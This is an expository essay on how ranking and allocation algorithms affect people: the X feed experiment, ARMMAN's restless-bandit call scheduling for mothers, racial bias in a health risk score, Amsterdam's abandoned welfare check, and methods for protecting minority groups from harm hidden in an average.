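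Approval can mislead even when the system isn't trying to change anyone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values and pulls the user towards it. Meanwhile circumstances change at a speed v, and people adapt to them at a rate w. If α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how fast it updates its estimate, people's values end up behind their circumstances by

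lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the researchers' default values of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 20v when the assistant has no pull, 40v when α is 0.1, and 120v when α is 0.5. But the gap between the user and the assistant's estimate is 10v in every case, so users who ask whether the assistant still understands them will get the same reassuring answer however far behind both have fallen. The model assumes that some set of values fits the circumstances best, which many people would dispute, and it has not been fitted to data about real users. It is useful for showing that a system can match its users closely while a problem grows.

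### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best experimental evidence about lasting change comes from the study of X that Gauthier and colleagues ran in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. They recruited active American users through YouGov, and 4,965 completed the study. At the start, 76% used the default algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

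This design contains two experiments. One measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who started on the chronological feed, and the other measures the effect of switching it off for people who started on the algorithmic feed. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who kept their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
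| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | **+0.11** | +0.04 |
| Belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | **+0.12** | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effects in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. They are small for any one person but noticeable across a population. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They did not become more Republican or more hostile to the other party. Most of the change was among Republicans and independents,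 while Democrats' views hardly changed.

To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear there, and liberal posts 3% more likely.

People who switched the algorithm on then began to follow some of the accounts they were seeing, and became more likely to follow conservative political activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, which consist of posts from followed accounts. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so going back to the chronological setting would not have restored their original feeds. People who had used the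 algorithm before the study had presumably already followed accounts this way, and seven weeks without it made no significant difference to the kinds of accounts they followed.

The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off, so the two columns of the table describe different people. Users of the chronological feed had deliberately changed a default. They were also slightly older on average and more likely to have a college education and to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might account for some of it. A small sample is a less likely explanation of the asymmetry, since the switching-off experiment had 3,759 participants and the switching-on experiment only 1,206.

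The conservative direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the shift is a by-product of ranking by engagement, which could favour other politics elsewhere.

### Does this explain the Facebook results?

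Before this study, the main evidence suggested otherwise. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook the switch raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and cut exposure to uncivil content by almost half. Users also spent much less time on both platforms, but their polarisation, political knowledge and participation did not change significantly.

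The asymmetry could explain why the two studies differ. Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm *off*, for people who had used it for years, and switching it off had no political effect on X either. When Meta's results came out, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed internal company documents, similarly argued that thousands of users had already joined huge groups by the time the experiment began, and that these groups would have flooded a chronological feed (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

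Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on polarisation in either direction, so there is nothing to reconcile on that outcome. The asymmetry matters for opinions about policies and current events, where other explanations remain possible. One is interference, as Milli and colleagues note, because everyone else still had the algorithm and wrote for it. Another is that Meta was changing the algorithm used as the comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election. It estimates that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in that period. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an unusually careful version of the algorithm.

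A second experiment from the same collaboration makes the followed-accounts explanation less certain. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that reducing what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes. If such posts were all that kept people's opinions in place, showing fewer of them should have had some effect. The test isn't decisive, because two thirds of the posts remained, but it suggests that opinions may last even when the posts that encouraged them become rarer. However, Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether, and so also lost their followed accounts, became less polarised.

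The asymmetry thus plausibly explains why the studies differ, but nobody has tested it on Facebook. A test would require people who had never used the algorithmic feed, and few were left by 2020.

### Why a late off switch may not be enough

Switching off a ranking algorithm stops further influence but may not undo the changes it has already caused in its users. This matters for policies such as Australia's plan to make chronological feeds the default. New users would start without the algorithm's suggestions, but people who have used it for years would get a chronological feed built from accounts it helped them find. If a test switched these existing users to a chronological feed and found no change, the algorithm could still have harmed them earlier.

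Retraining has the same weakness, because a platform that replaces a harmful model with one trained on recent behaviour is learning from people the old model influenced. Carroll and colleagues point out that once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, asking him again will only confirm that he wants more of them.

An operator could prepare for this by recording which accounts each person follows before a change to the ranking, and later showing them a list of the accounts they have added since. Some people would remove a few, but many would probably keep them all because they now like what they read. If the operator removed the accounts for them, it would override their present preferences in favour of ones they no longer hold.

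## How does a health programme's system choose whom to help?

Unlike the operator of a feed, ARMMAN openly tries to change what people do, and its difficulty is deciding who gets extra encouragement. *Expanding impact of mobile health programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that health workers could make 1,000 calls a week while about 20,000 women joined the programme every month, or roughly one call for every five women who joined. At the start of each week, SAHELI produced a list of women to call. An app divided the list at random among the health workers, who tried each number up to three times and handled the conversations themselves.

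The researchers first tried to predict who would stop listening. *Missed calls, Automated Calls and Health Support* (Nishtala, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2020) analysed the call records of more than 300,000 women to identify those who might not engage. But such a forecast can flag far more women than anyone has time to phone, and it doesn't show whether a call would help, since some of them will drop out whatever a health worker says. The researchers therefore modelled the effect of a call instead.

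### Two states and a weekly budget

SAHELI treats the choice as a *restless bandit* problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a few coins must choose which arms to pull. Here each mother is an arm, and pulling it means phoning her. The problem is called restless because a mother's situation can change every week whether or not anyone phones her.

In the model, a mother is either listening or not listening in any given week. Her chance of listening the next week depends on whether she is listening now and whether she gets a call, which gives four probabilities for each mother. The system earns one point each week for every mother who listens. It tries to earn as many points as possible over time, counting later weeks slightly less, within the weekly limit on calls.

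A large programme cannot feasibly compute the best possible schedule, because even 20 mothers have more than a million combinations of states. SAHELI instead scores each mother separately and calls those with the highest scores, using a shortcut that the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. The score is based on a hypothetical payment that the planner receives for every week it leaves a certain mother alone. If the payment is tiny, the planner should call her, and if it is large enough, the planner should take the money. Her score, called the *Whittle index*, is the payment at which the two choices are equally good, so it measures what a call to her is worth.

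Suppose that two invented mothers, Asha and Bina, have both stopped listening, and that calls make no difference to mothers who are already listening. Let p be a mother's chance of listening next week without a call, q her chance with one, and r the chance that she keeps listening once she has started. If each week counts γ times as much as the one before, the index is

index = γ(q − p) × 1 / (1 − γ(r − p))

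The first part is how much the call raises her chance of listening next week. The fraction is the value of having her back, which is one point for that week plus the value of the later weeks in which she is more likely to be listening as a result. The table uses γ = 0.9.

| | Asha | Bina |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call (p) | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call (q) | 15% | 70% |
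| Chance of continuing once she listens (r) | 80% | 80% |
| Value of having her back | 3.08 | 1.82 |
| Whittle index | 0.28 | **0.65** |

Bina gets the call because a call makes the difference for her four times in ten, compared with one in ten for Asha. Asha ranks lower even though she is much more likely to be lost to the programme and having her back would be worth more, since she would seldom return by herself. Neither index takes health into account, so the order would be the same if Asha were severely anaemic and Bina perfectly well.

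The index does account for effects beyond the next week. If a call would raise a third mother's chance of listening from 60% to 75%, her immediate gain is larger than Asha's, but her index is only 0.16 because she would probably start listening again soon anyway. A rule that considered only the next week's gain would call her before Asha. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated populations that mixed mothers who start listening again without help with mothers who rarely do, and found that this rule could perform worse than choosing mothers at random.

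Public descriptions of the system don't clearly distinguish women who need a call from women who would respond to one. Tambe and Taneja, writing for Google in *Making every call count*, say that the model identified the women "most at risk of disengaging", which would put Asha first. ARMMAN's *mMITRA* page describes choosing women by how likely the call is to succeed, which is closer to the actual method.

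### Learning who will respond

Nobody knows a real mother's four probabilities, because a woman who has just enrolled has no record of listening and few women in the older records ever received a call. Mate and colleagues therefore sorted 4,238 past participants into 40 groups by how their listening had changed without calls. They then trained a model to predict a new mother's group from her enrolment details, such as her age, education, income and whose phone she uses. Her priority therefore depends on how similar women behaved in the past.

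That version predicted the probabilities first and ranked the mothers afterwards. The most accurate predictions don't always produce the best list. If the model put Asha's index at 0.5 instead of 0.28, Bina would still come first and the mistake would do no harm. But a much smaller error about two mothers near the cut-off would send a call to the wrong one.

*Decision-focused learning* trains the prediction model to improve the list of mothers to call. The software predicts the probabilities, computes the indices, and estimates from past records how much listening the resulting calls would have produced. It then adjusts the model in small steps to raise that estimate. A sharp cut-off would make these small adjustments impossible, so during training each mother has a probability of receiving a call instead of being definitely on or off the list.

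Verma and colleagues conclude from their five years with SAHELI that a slightly inaccurate model that leads to better decisions is preferable to a very accurate one that doesn't. This is persuasive as long as the measure of a better decision is sound. A model trained for accuracy is trained to make correct predictions about each mother, whatever goal those predictions later serve. But a decision-focused model is trained to make predictions that lead to more listening, so if listening is the wrong goal, the mistake affects the predictions as well as the ranking.

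### What the trials found

The first trial began in April 2021, a year before the launch. Mate and colleagues divided 23,003 women at random into three groups for seven weeks. The charity did not initiate calls to one group. In the other two, health workers phoned an average of 225 women a week. The restless bandit selected the women to call in one of these groups, and in the other they were chosen by date of enrolment, a method known as "round robin". Verma and colleagues describe a second trial, which compared the two ways of training the model in three groups of 3,000 women. One group received no calls, and the other two each received 300 calls a week for six weeks.

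Both trials counted *engagement drops*. If 100 women were listening at the start and 90 are listening in a later week, that week adds ten drops to the total.

| Trial | How the system chose | Fewer drops than with no calls |
|---|---|---|
| 23,003 women, 7 weeks | Restless bandit, two stages | 32% (p = 0.044) |
| | Round robin | 5% (p = 0.74) |
| 9,000 women, 6 weeks | Restless bandit, decision-focused | 31% |
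| | Restless bandit, two stages | 10% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the calls had no effect. Compared with round robin, the bandit had 28% fewer drops, but the p-value was 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first trial is therefore better evidence that the bandit's calls beat no calls than that they beat round-robin calls. About 1,575 calls prevented 622 drops, or roughly 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call by the end of the trial.

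In the first week, the bandit called only women who weren't listening, all from four of the 40 groups, each with a good chance of responding. Round robin drew from 20 groups, and 64% of its calls went to women who weren't listening. By the seventh week, 31% of the non-listeners the bandit had chosen in week one were listening again, compared with 14% of those round robin had chosen.

The second trial supports decision-focused learning, which ARMMAN later used. Results varied considerably between the trials, with the two-stage approach preventing 32% of drops in one and 10% in the other.

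More listening should improve health, but this is harder to establish. In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024) found that calls chosen by the system added about seven seconds of listening to each automated message. The mothers' overall scores in a health survey did not differ significantly, even among those whose listening had improved (p = 0.13).

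*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial, with 34,453 women in three monthly cohorts. For half the women, the system could choose whom to call. For the other half, the researchers ran the same software without making the calls, to see whom it would have chosen. Interviewers who didn't know which group a woman belonged to later surveyed about 1,550 of those chosen. The researchers matched women from the two groups who had nearly equal Whittle indices. These are some of the results for the first two cohorts.

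| Answer | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still takes calcium after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still takes iron after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |
| Took the recommended iron during pregnancy | 83.6% | 82.7% | 0.78 |
| Knows that a baby should feed at night | 98.2% | 96.2% | 0.10 |

An extra six mothers in a hundred taking calcium would be worth the price of a phone call, but this result may be due to chance. Of the survey's 22 listed questions, only the calcium and birth-weight results pass the 5% threshold. Even if the calls had no effect, there would be about a 30% chance of two or more such results, assuming the answers were independent. The iron result is hardly stronger than the night-feeding result, which is in the opposite direction.

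The third cohort showed no significant difference. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that its members already listened so much that listening more taught them little. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The comparison also includes only the women who answered the call, about three quarters of those chosen, while the control group was not filtered this way. Women who answer a health worker's call may also be more careful about their supplements, and matching on the index may not remove that difference.

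The researchers interpret the birth-weight question as a test of whether mothers know their baby's weight, but 99% of both groups said they knew it. The scoring treats 2.5 kg or more as the correct answer, so a mother who accurately reported a lighter baby would apparently be marked wrong. The result may therefore reflect heavier babies rather than better-informed mothers, and heavier babies would be a more important finding if it held up.

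Tambe and Taneja give the gains as 22% for iron, 28% for calcium and nearly 9% for birth weight, without mentioning the third cohort. These are relative increases, and the 22% for iron corresponds to five more women in a hundred. Because the control group received no calls, the study also can't show whether choosing whom to call by Whittle index improves health more than round robin would.

### When listening is the wrong thing to reward

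The trials measured whether SAHELI met its objective, but ARMMAN's staff found a fault in the objective itself. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) reports from interviews that the system was giving similar priority to mothers at very different risk of complications in pregnancy. The staff thought this was wrong, because lower-risk mothers have other resources and people to turn to. The system was working as designed, since its objective counted one point for any mother who listened, regardless of her risk.

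ARMMAN scores risk from 0 to 3, with one point each for little education, low income and not owning a phone. The charity has found that the score correlates strongly with later health. But the score is another proxy, like cost when a hospital uses it to estimate medical need. An educated, well-off woman who owns a phone would score 0 even if she had dangerously high blood pressure.

The obvious fix is to give some mothers' listening more weight. Asha's index rises in proportion to the points she earns, so she would overtake Bina if a week of her listening counted more than about 2.4 times as much. These are the weights in Harsanyi's formula, and his theorem does not determine their values. They are difficult to set by hand for thousands of mothers because their effect depends on everyone's probabilities and on the number of calls.

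Jain and colleagues tried a simple version. They gave each low-risk mother 0.3 points whether or not she listened, so calling her gained no points, and each high-risk mother one point for listening. In simulations, calls moved to the high-risk group, but 388 of its 597 members had no chance of receiving a call. Among high-risk mothers, the ranking still favoured those who would respond best.

Their alternative, WHIRL, lets staff describe the calls they want and works out the points from that. This is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a goal from examples of good decisions. Nobody could write out an ideal call list for every week, so WHIRL builds the examples from an instruction about groups:

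1. The manager of the service calls sees which kinds of mothers received calls over the past ten weeks.
2. She gives a directive, such as "move calls from risk groups 0 and 1 to groups 2 and 3".
3. The software rewrites the old call lists to fit. It takes calls from randomly chosen women in the first groups and gives them to randomly chosen women in the others.
4. It searches for the points for each mother that would have made the rewritten lists most likely.
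5. It simulates the coming weeks under the old and new points, and the manager approves the change or gives a different directive.

Random reassignment in the third step spreads the examples across the whole target group. With WHIRL's points, only seven of the 597 high-risk mothers had no chance of a call.

The fifth step protects against directives with consequences the manager didn't foresee, and shows her the trade-offs. In the simulations, listening rose among high-risk mothers and fell among lower-risk ones, which ARMMAN may well accept. But the gains from calling harder-to-reach women can be small. One directive moved calls from well-educated women with their own phones to less-educated women who relied on a relative's. Calls to women without their own phones rose by 54%, but their listening rose by only 1%. When a directive instead favoured women with the largest expected response,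 calls to them rose by 260% and their listening by 11%. Whether it is worthwhile to favour the harder-to-reach women depends on how much more a week of listening matters to a woman with few other sources of advice, which the software can't determine.

Jain and colleagues tested WHIRL only on past data, from 2,127 mothers in Mumbai who were eligible for a total of 71 calls a week in 2021. They wrote that more work was needed before deployment, and Verma and colleagues' history of the project, which runs to summer 2025, doesn't report any.

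### Asking for a different objective in words

Someone still has to define a directive's groups in code. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets an official type a request in ordinary English instead. Google's language model Gemini Pro receives the request and a list of what the programme records about each mother. It writes several formulas for awarding points, and a simulation shows which groups would listen more under each. The model then picks the formula that seems to fit the request best and starts another attempt from it.

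The researchers tested 16 requests in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. For each request, they wrote their own formula to represent what the official meant. On a scale where random calls score 0 and the human-written formula scores 1, the language model's formulas averaged 0.93 and SAHELI's standard objective averaged 0.57.

The method did worst on vague requests. One concerned "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant those who used a husband's or relative's phone. The language model's first formula also gave extra points to women who couldn't read or who preferred evening calls. Its revised formula required both a husband's phone and enrolment through certain organisations, though nobody had asked for the enrolment condition.

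Even a clear request can lead to very different formulas. When the request was to favour the oldest mothers, the human-written formula gave their listening 21 times the weight of anyone else's, while the language model's final formula gave it 1.2 times the weight. Both formulas prioritise older mothers, so an official can't tell from her request alone which policy she will get. She needs to see the simulated results before approving a formula.

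Requests with two parts raise the problem of aggregation again. If an official asks the system to favour both low-income mothers and older mothers, the groups compete for the same calls. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier method sometimes strongly favoured one group, and sometimes chose a formula when another available one would have served both groups better. They therefore let the language model write the candidate formulas but not choose among them. A separate program scores each candidate on each part of the request and combines the scores with a social welfare function that the official selects.

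The options include total welfare, Nash welfare and maximin. Each can favour a different candidate, as happened with the invented district's repair plans. The official must now openly decide how to balance the two groups, a choice the language model previously made without explanation.

A request can also hurt people it doesn't mention. When the researchers asked for priority for low-income mothers, listening fell among highly educated ones. Telling the language model to avoid such side effects did little to reduce them and eliminated the benefit to the intended groups. Adding a separate score for "don't shift listening between other groups" cut the unintended shifts by about two thirds, while the intended groups gained at least as much as before. These tests used real mothers' characteristics and listening records, but the researchers had to invent the effects of calls because the real data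 contained too few.

Later work tries to make the translation from words to points more reliable. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) trains a language model for this task and warns that the small datasets typical of public health make misalignment more likely. *VORTEX* (2025) has a language model repeatedly adjust the points to balance total benefit against stated preferences, and proves that this process reaches a trade-off where neither can improve without worsening the other. Many such trade-offs usually exist, so somebody still has to choose among them. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) adds that formulas written this way may inherit biases and inconsistencies from the language people use.

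### Who gives the corrections?

In all these methods, the person who corrects the system works for the programme. In WHIRL, the service call manager gives the directives. *Balancing Act* uses a welfare function to combine the parts of an official's request. Its "voters" are therefore the official's own goals, and a group has a vote only if she mentions it. Mothers agree to join the programme and can request a call by ringing the charity and hanging up, but neither lets them say whether the system should favour the women at greatest risk or those who respond best.

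There are good reasons to rely on the staff. They know which women do badly after the birth, and they can compare thousands of cases, while a mother knows only her own. They also noticed that the objective was wrong. But Jain and colleagues expect managers in different Indian states to give different directives because local customs and programmes differ. Some of that variation would be sensible, but the directives would also depend on who happened to hold the job.

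ARMMAN now uses this programme as a testing ground for Kilkari, the Indian government's national service, which has reached more than 60 million women and children. In Kilkari's first AI pilot, with about 17,500 participants in Odisha, a system learned what time of day each woman was likely to answer an automated call, and raised answering rates by up to 12% in some time slots. The pilot avoided the hardest choices, because calling one woman at a better hour usually takes little from anyone else. If Kilkari also adopted a system for rationing health workers' calls, a manager's view of who should come first could affect millions of women who had no part in forming it.

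## How can a good average hide harm to a minority, and what protects them?

ARMMAN's staff knew the women in their programme, so they noticed when the system gave similar priority to mothers with very different levels of risk. They could not have seen this in the programme's average, because total listening can rise while the women most at risk fall behind.

An average can hide harm to a minority in three ways. The proxy may understate what the group needs. The measurements may be right, but the group may be too small to change the average much. Or people whom the system serves badly may stop using it, so its next version learns from fewer of them. The remedy depends on the cause, since giving a group more weight in the average does little if the system measures its needs wrongly.

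### A proxy that understates one group's needs

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, whom they choose using commercial software. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs and scores of one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later medical records. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

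The software predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. All of the patients had insurance, but poverty can make it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of lower trust in the health system and of bias among doctors. Patients who receive less care have lower bills, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs relative to White patients' even though it predicted costs accurately. Leaving race out of the software's inputs did not prevent this bias.

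To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is a rough upper limit on what better software could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which software would have to predict.

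The other estimate is more realistic. The researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model's highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's, so a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would lose some accuracy by switching.

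Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most health conditions within each score band would have given 26.9%.

The study didn't name the software or its developer. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight of the largest American health insurers and two major hospitals declined to comment on the results. So patients elsewhere had no easy way to find out whether a similar tool had ranked them by cost.

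### Amsterdam tries to build a fair welfare check

Amsterdam knew about such risks before it started. An algorithm had played a leading role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud (Lighthouse Reports, *The Limits of Ethical AI*). Rotterdam had used a system that ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and told journalists that it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

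Amsterdam's system, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for further investigation. The Dutch government's algorithm register describes a model that used 15 data points, learned from historical data and passed its results to an employee for checking. The entry also cites, as an advantage of the new approach, the city's analysis of bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

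Historical data are a proxy here too, because they record what past investigators looked for as well as what applicants did. The city revised an early version of Smart Check after it gave biased results in testing. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post, reports that this version unfairly targeted migrants and men, and that the city's corrections included reweighting the training data.

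A common form of reweighting changes how much each old file counts in training. Suppose the old files contain 100 applications from migrants, of which investigators marked 30 as problematic, and 100 from Dutch nationals, of which they marked 20. The developer counts each marked migrant file as 25/30 of a file and each marked Dutch file as 25/20, then adjusts the unmarked files so that each group still adds up to 100. Both groups now appear to have a 25% rate of problems, so a model trained on the weighted files is less likely to treat being a migrant as a sign of a problem.

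If prejudice caused the original difference, this correction removes it. But if part of the difference was real, or if new applicants differ from old ones, the model flags too many Dutch nationals. No one can tell from the files alone which is true.

An overcorrection of this kind would fit the results of the city's pilot. When the city tried the revised system on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reported. The errors now fell on Dutch nationals and women, according to The Digital Speaker. The pilot showed that the system was still not "fair and effective", in the words of the Pulitzer Center, and the city abandoned it.

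Effectiveness matters to this decision as well as fairness. Investigations burden innocent applicants, and a check that doesn't reliably find problems gives the city little justification for that burden. But stopping the pilot did not make welfare checks fair, because the city still relied on the kind of human decisions that had produced the historical data. The pilot's clearest benefit may be the evidence it left. In response to a public records request, Amsterdam disclosed several versions of the model and data on how it had judged real applicants. France's social security agency, by contrast, confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its own model for bias.

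### A small group in a large total

Perfect measurement would not have protected everyone in these cases, because a system that maximises a total can harm a small group knowingly. Suppose a city's system repeatedly has to answer two yes-or-no questions. One is whether to divert traffic through a particular estate during roadworks, and the other is whether to mend small faults before they grow. A dial describes how the system answers each question. At 1 it always answers yes, at −1 it always answers no, and at 0 it tosses a coin. Compared with tossing a coin for everything, people gain

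majority (80% of residents): t₁ + t₂

minority (the 20% who live on the estate): −3t₁ + t₂

Early repairs help everyone equally. Diversions help each majority resident a little and harm each minority resident three times as much. The weighted total is

0.8(t₁ + t₂) + 0.2(−3t₁ + t₂) = 0.2t₁ + t₂

The average gain is highest, at 1.2, when both dials are at 1. Each person in the majority then gains 2, and each person in the minority loses 2. An official who saw only the average would think the policy was working well.

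### When badly served people leave

People harmed by a service may also stop using it. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can make a system unfair even if it starts out serving two equally large groups equally well.

One of their examples can be told as a phone line that reads health messages to everyone at the same speed. It has 1,000 listeners who want a slow voice, at −1 on a speed scale, and 1,000 who want a fast one, at +1. A listener's loss is the square of the difference between the actual speed and the one she wants, and she stays for another round with probability e^(−loss). Each round, 632 new listeners of each kind join. At a speed of 0, everyone's loss is 1, so about 368 listeners of each kind stay, and the newcomers bring both groups back to 1,000.

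Now suppose chance produces 1,040 fast listeners and 960 slow ones. The speed that minimises the average loss is the average preference, 0.04. That small change keeps a few more fast listeners and drives away a few more slow ones, so the gap between the groups grows from 80 people to 88 in one round. If the operator keeps retraining, the gap keeps growing until the line suits only the fast listeners. The average loss falls as this happens, because the people who dislike the service have left.

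Nobody on this phone line was prejudiced or measured anything wrongly. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equal treatment is unstable in this way whenever a small change in the mix of users shifts the groups' losses enough, relative to how readily people leave. Residents can't leave a city as easily, but their complaints could create the same feedback loop. Someone whose repair requests get no results may stop making them, and her street will then look well kept in the city's data.

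### Training for the people served worst

An operator can minimise the loss of the worst-served group instead of the average loss. This applies maximin to training, with losses in place of utilities. On the phone line, it would hold the speed at 0 even when fast listeners outnumbered the others, and the gap of 80 people would shrink to 29 in one round.

The operator can do this directly if it knows which group each person belongs to. Online services often don't know. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains a model for the worst case among many possible reweightings of its users. The operator chooses α, the smallest share of users that a protected group might make up, and allows every reweighting within a distance of

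(1/α − 1)²

from the actual population, as measured by a standard statistic called the chi-squared divergence. For a group of at least 20%, the limit is 16. The loss under the worst such reweighting is then at least as high as the average loss of any group of that size, whether or not anyone has identified the group. Pushing this upper bound down therefore limits how badly any such group can do.

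The method counts only people whose loss is above a threshold, and it squares the excess. With a threshold of 0.5, a person with a loss of 0.6 contributes 0.01 to the objective and a person with a loss of 1 contributes 0.25, or 25 times as much.

In a simulation with two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, ordinary training usually failed the group that happened to shrink after about 300 rounds, while the robust method kept its accuracy at about 80%. The researchers also tested an autocomplete tool. They trained models on 366,361 tweets with varying proportions of African-American English and asked online workers to retype tweets with the models' help. They used 1,000 workers' answers to simulate who would keep using the tool over time. For tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of users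 who would continue from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction with the other tweets fell slightly.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The researchers assigned tweets to workers regardless of the workers' own dialects, and nobody left a service. Comments also suggested that people especially liked having slang completed. The training objective did not measure that preference, so the improvement may be partly due to luck.

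Hashimoto and colleagues warn against using the method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The badly served group it finds may not match any group known to have suffered discrimination. It may even consist of errors or records planted by an attacker, which also produce high losses. They also accept that the method inherits old criticisms of maximin, including its extreme caution.

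### Putting a floor under people's welfare

A *welfare floor* is less demanding than maximin. The system still pursues the highest total, but it must not push any person or group below a set level. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the best policy that satisfies such floors.

They assume, as the linear reward models described earlier do, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as traffic and safety. A model's *impact vector*, ψ, records how far the model's choices shift each feature on average, compared with tossing a coin between the two options on offer. If θₙ is the list of weights that person n gives to the features, her welfare is

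Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

which means multiplying each weight by the impact on that feature and adding up the results. If a model raises traffic flow by 2 and safety by 0.5, a resident who gives them weights of 0.1 and 1 gets 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

Welfare depends on a model's internal settings in complicated ways, but it is a linear function of the impact vector. The achievable impact vectors form a convex shape with flat sides, so finding the best one is a *linear programme*, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. The operator can then work backwards from a vector to a model, because every vector inside the shape corresponds to essentially one model. A model can approach the vectors on the edge by becoming increasingly decisive.

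The two dials are a small example of this. The impact vector is (t₁, t₂), and the weights are (1, 1) for the majority and (−3, 1) for the minority. A floor that keeps the minority from doing worse than under coin tosses adds one linear condition, −3t₁ + t₂ ≥ 0. With the second dial at 1, the first can be at most one third, so the system approves two thirds of the diversions. The table compares this policy with others that also set the second dial to 1.

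| Rule | First dial | Majority | Minority | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 1 | 2 | −2 | **1.2** |
| Follow a random resident | 0.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 1.12 |
| Floor of 0 for the minority | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 |

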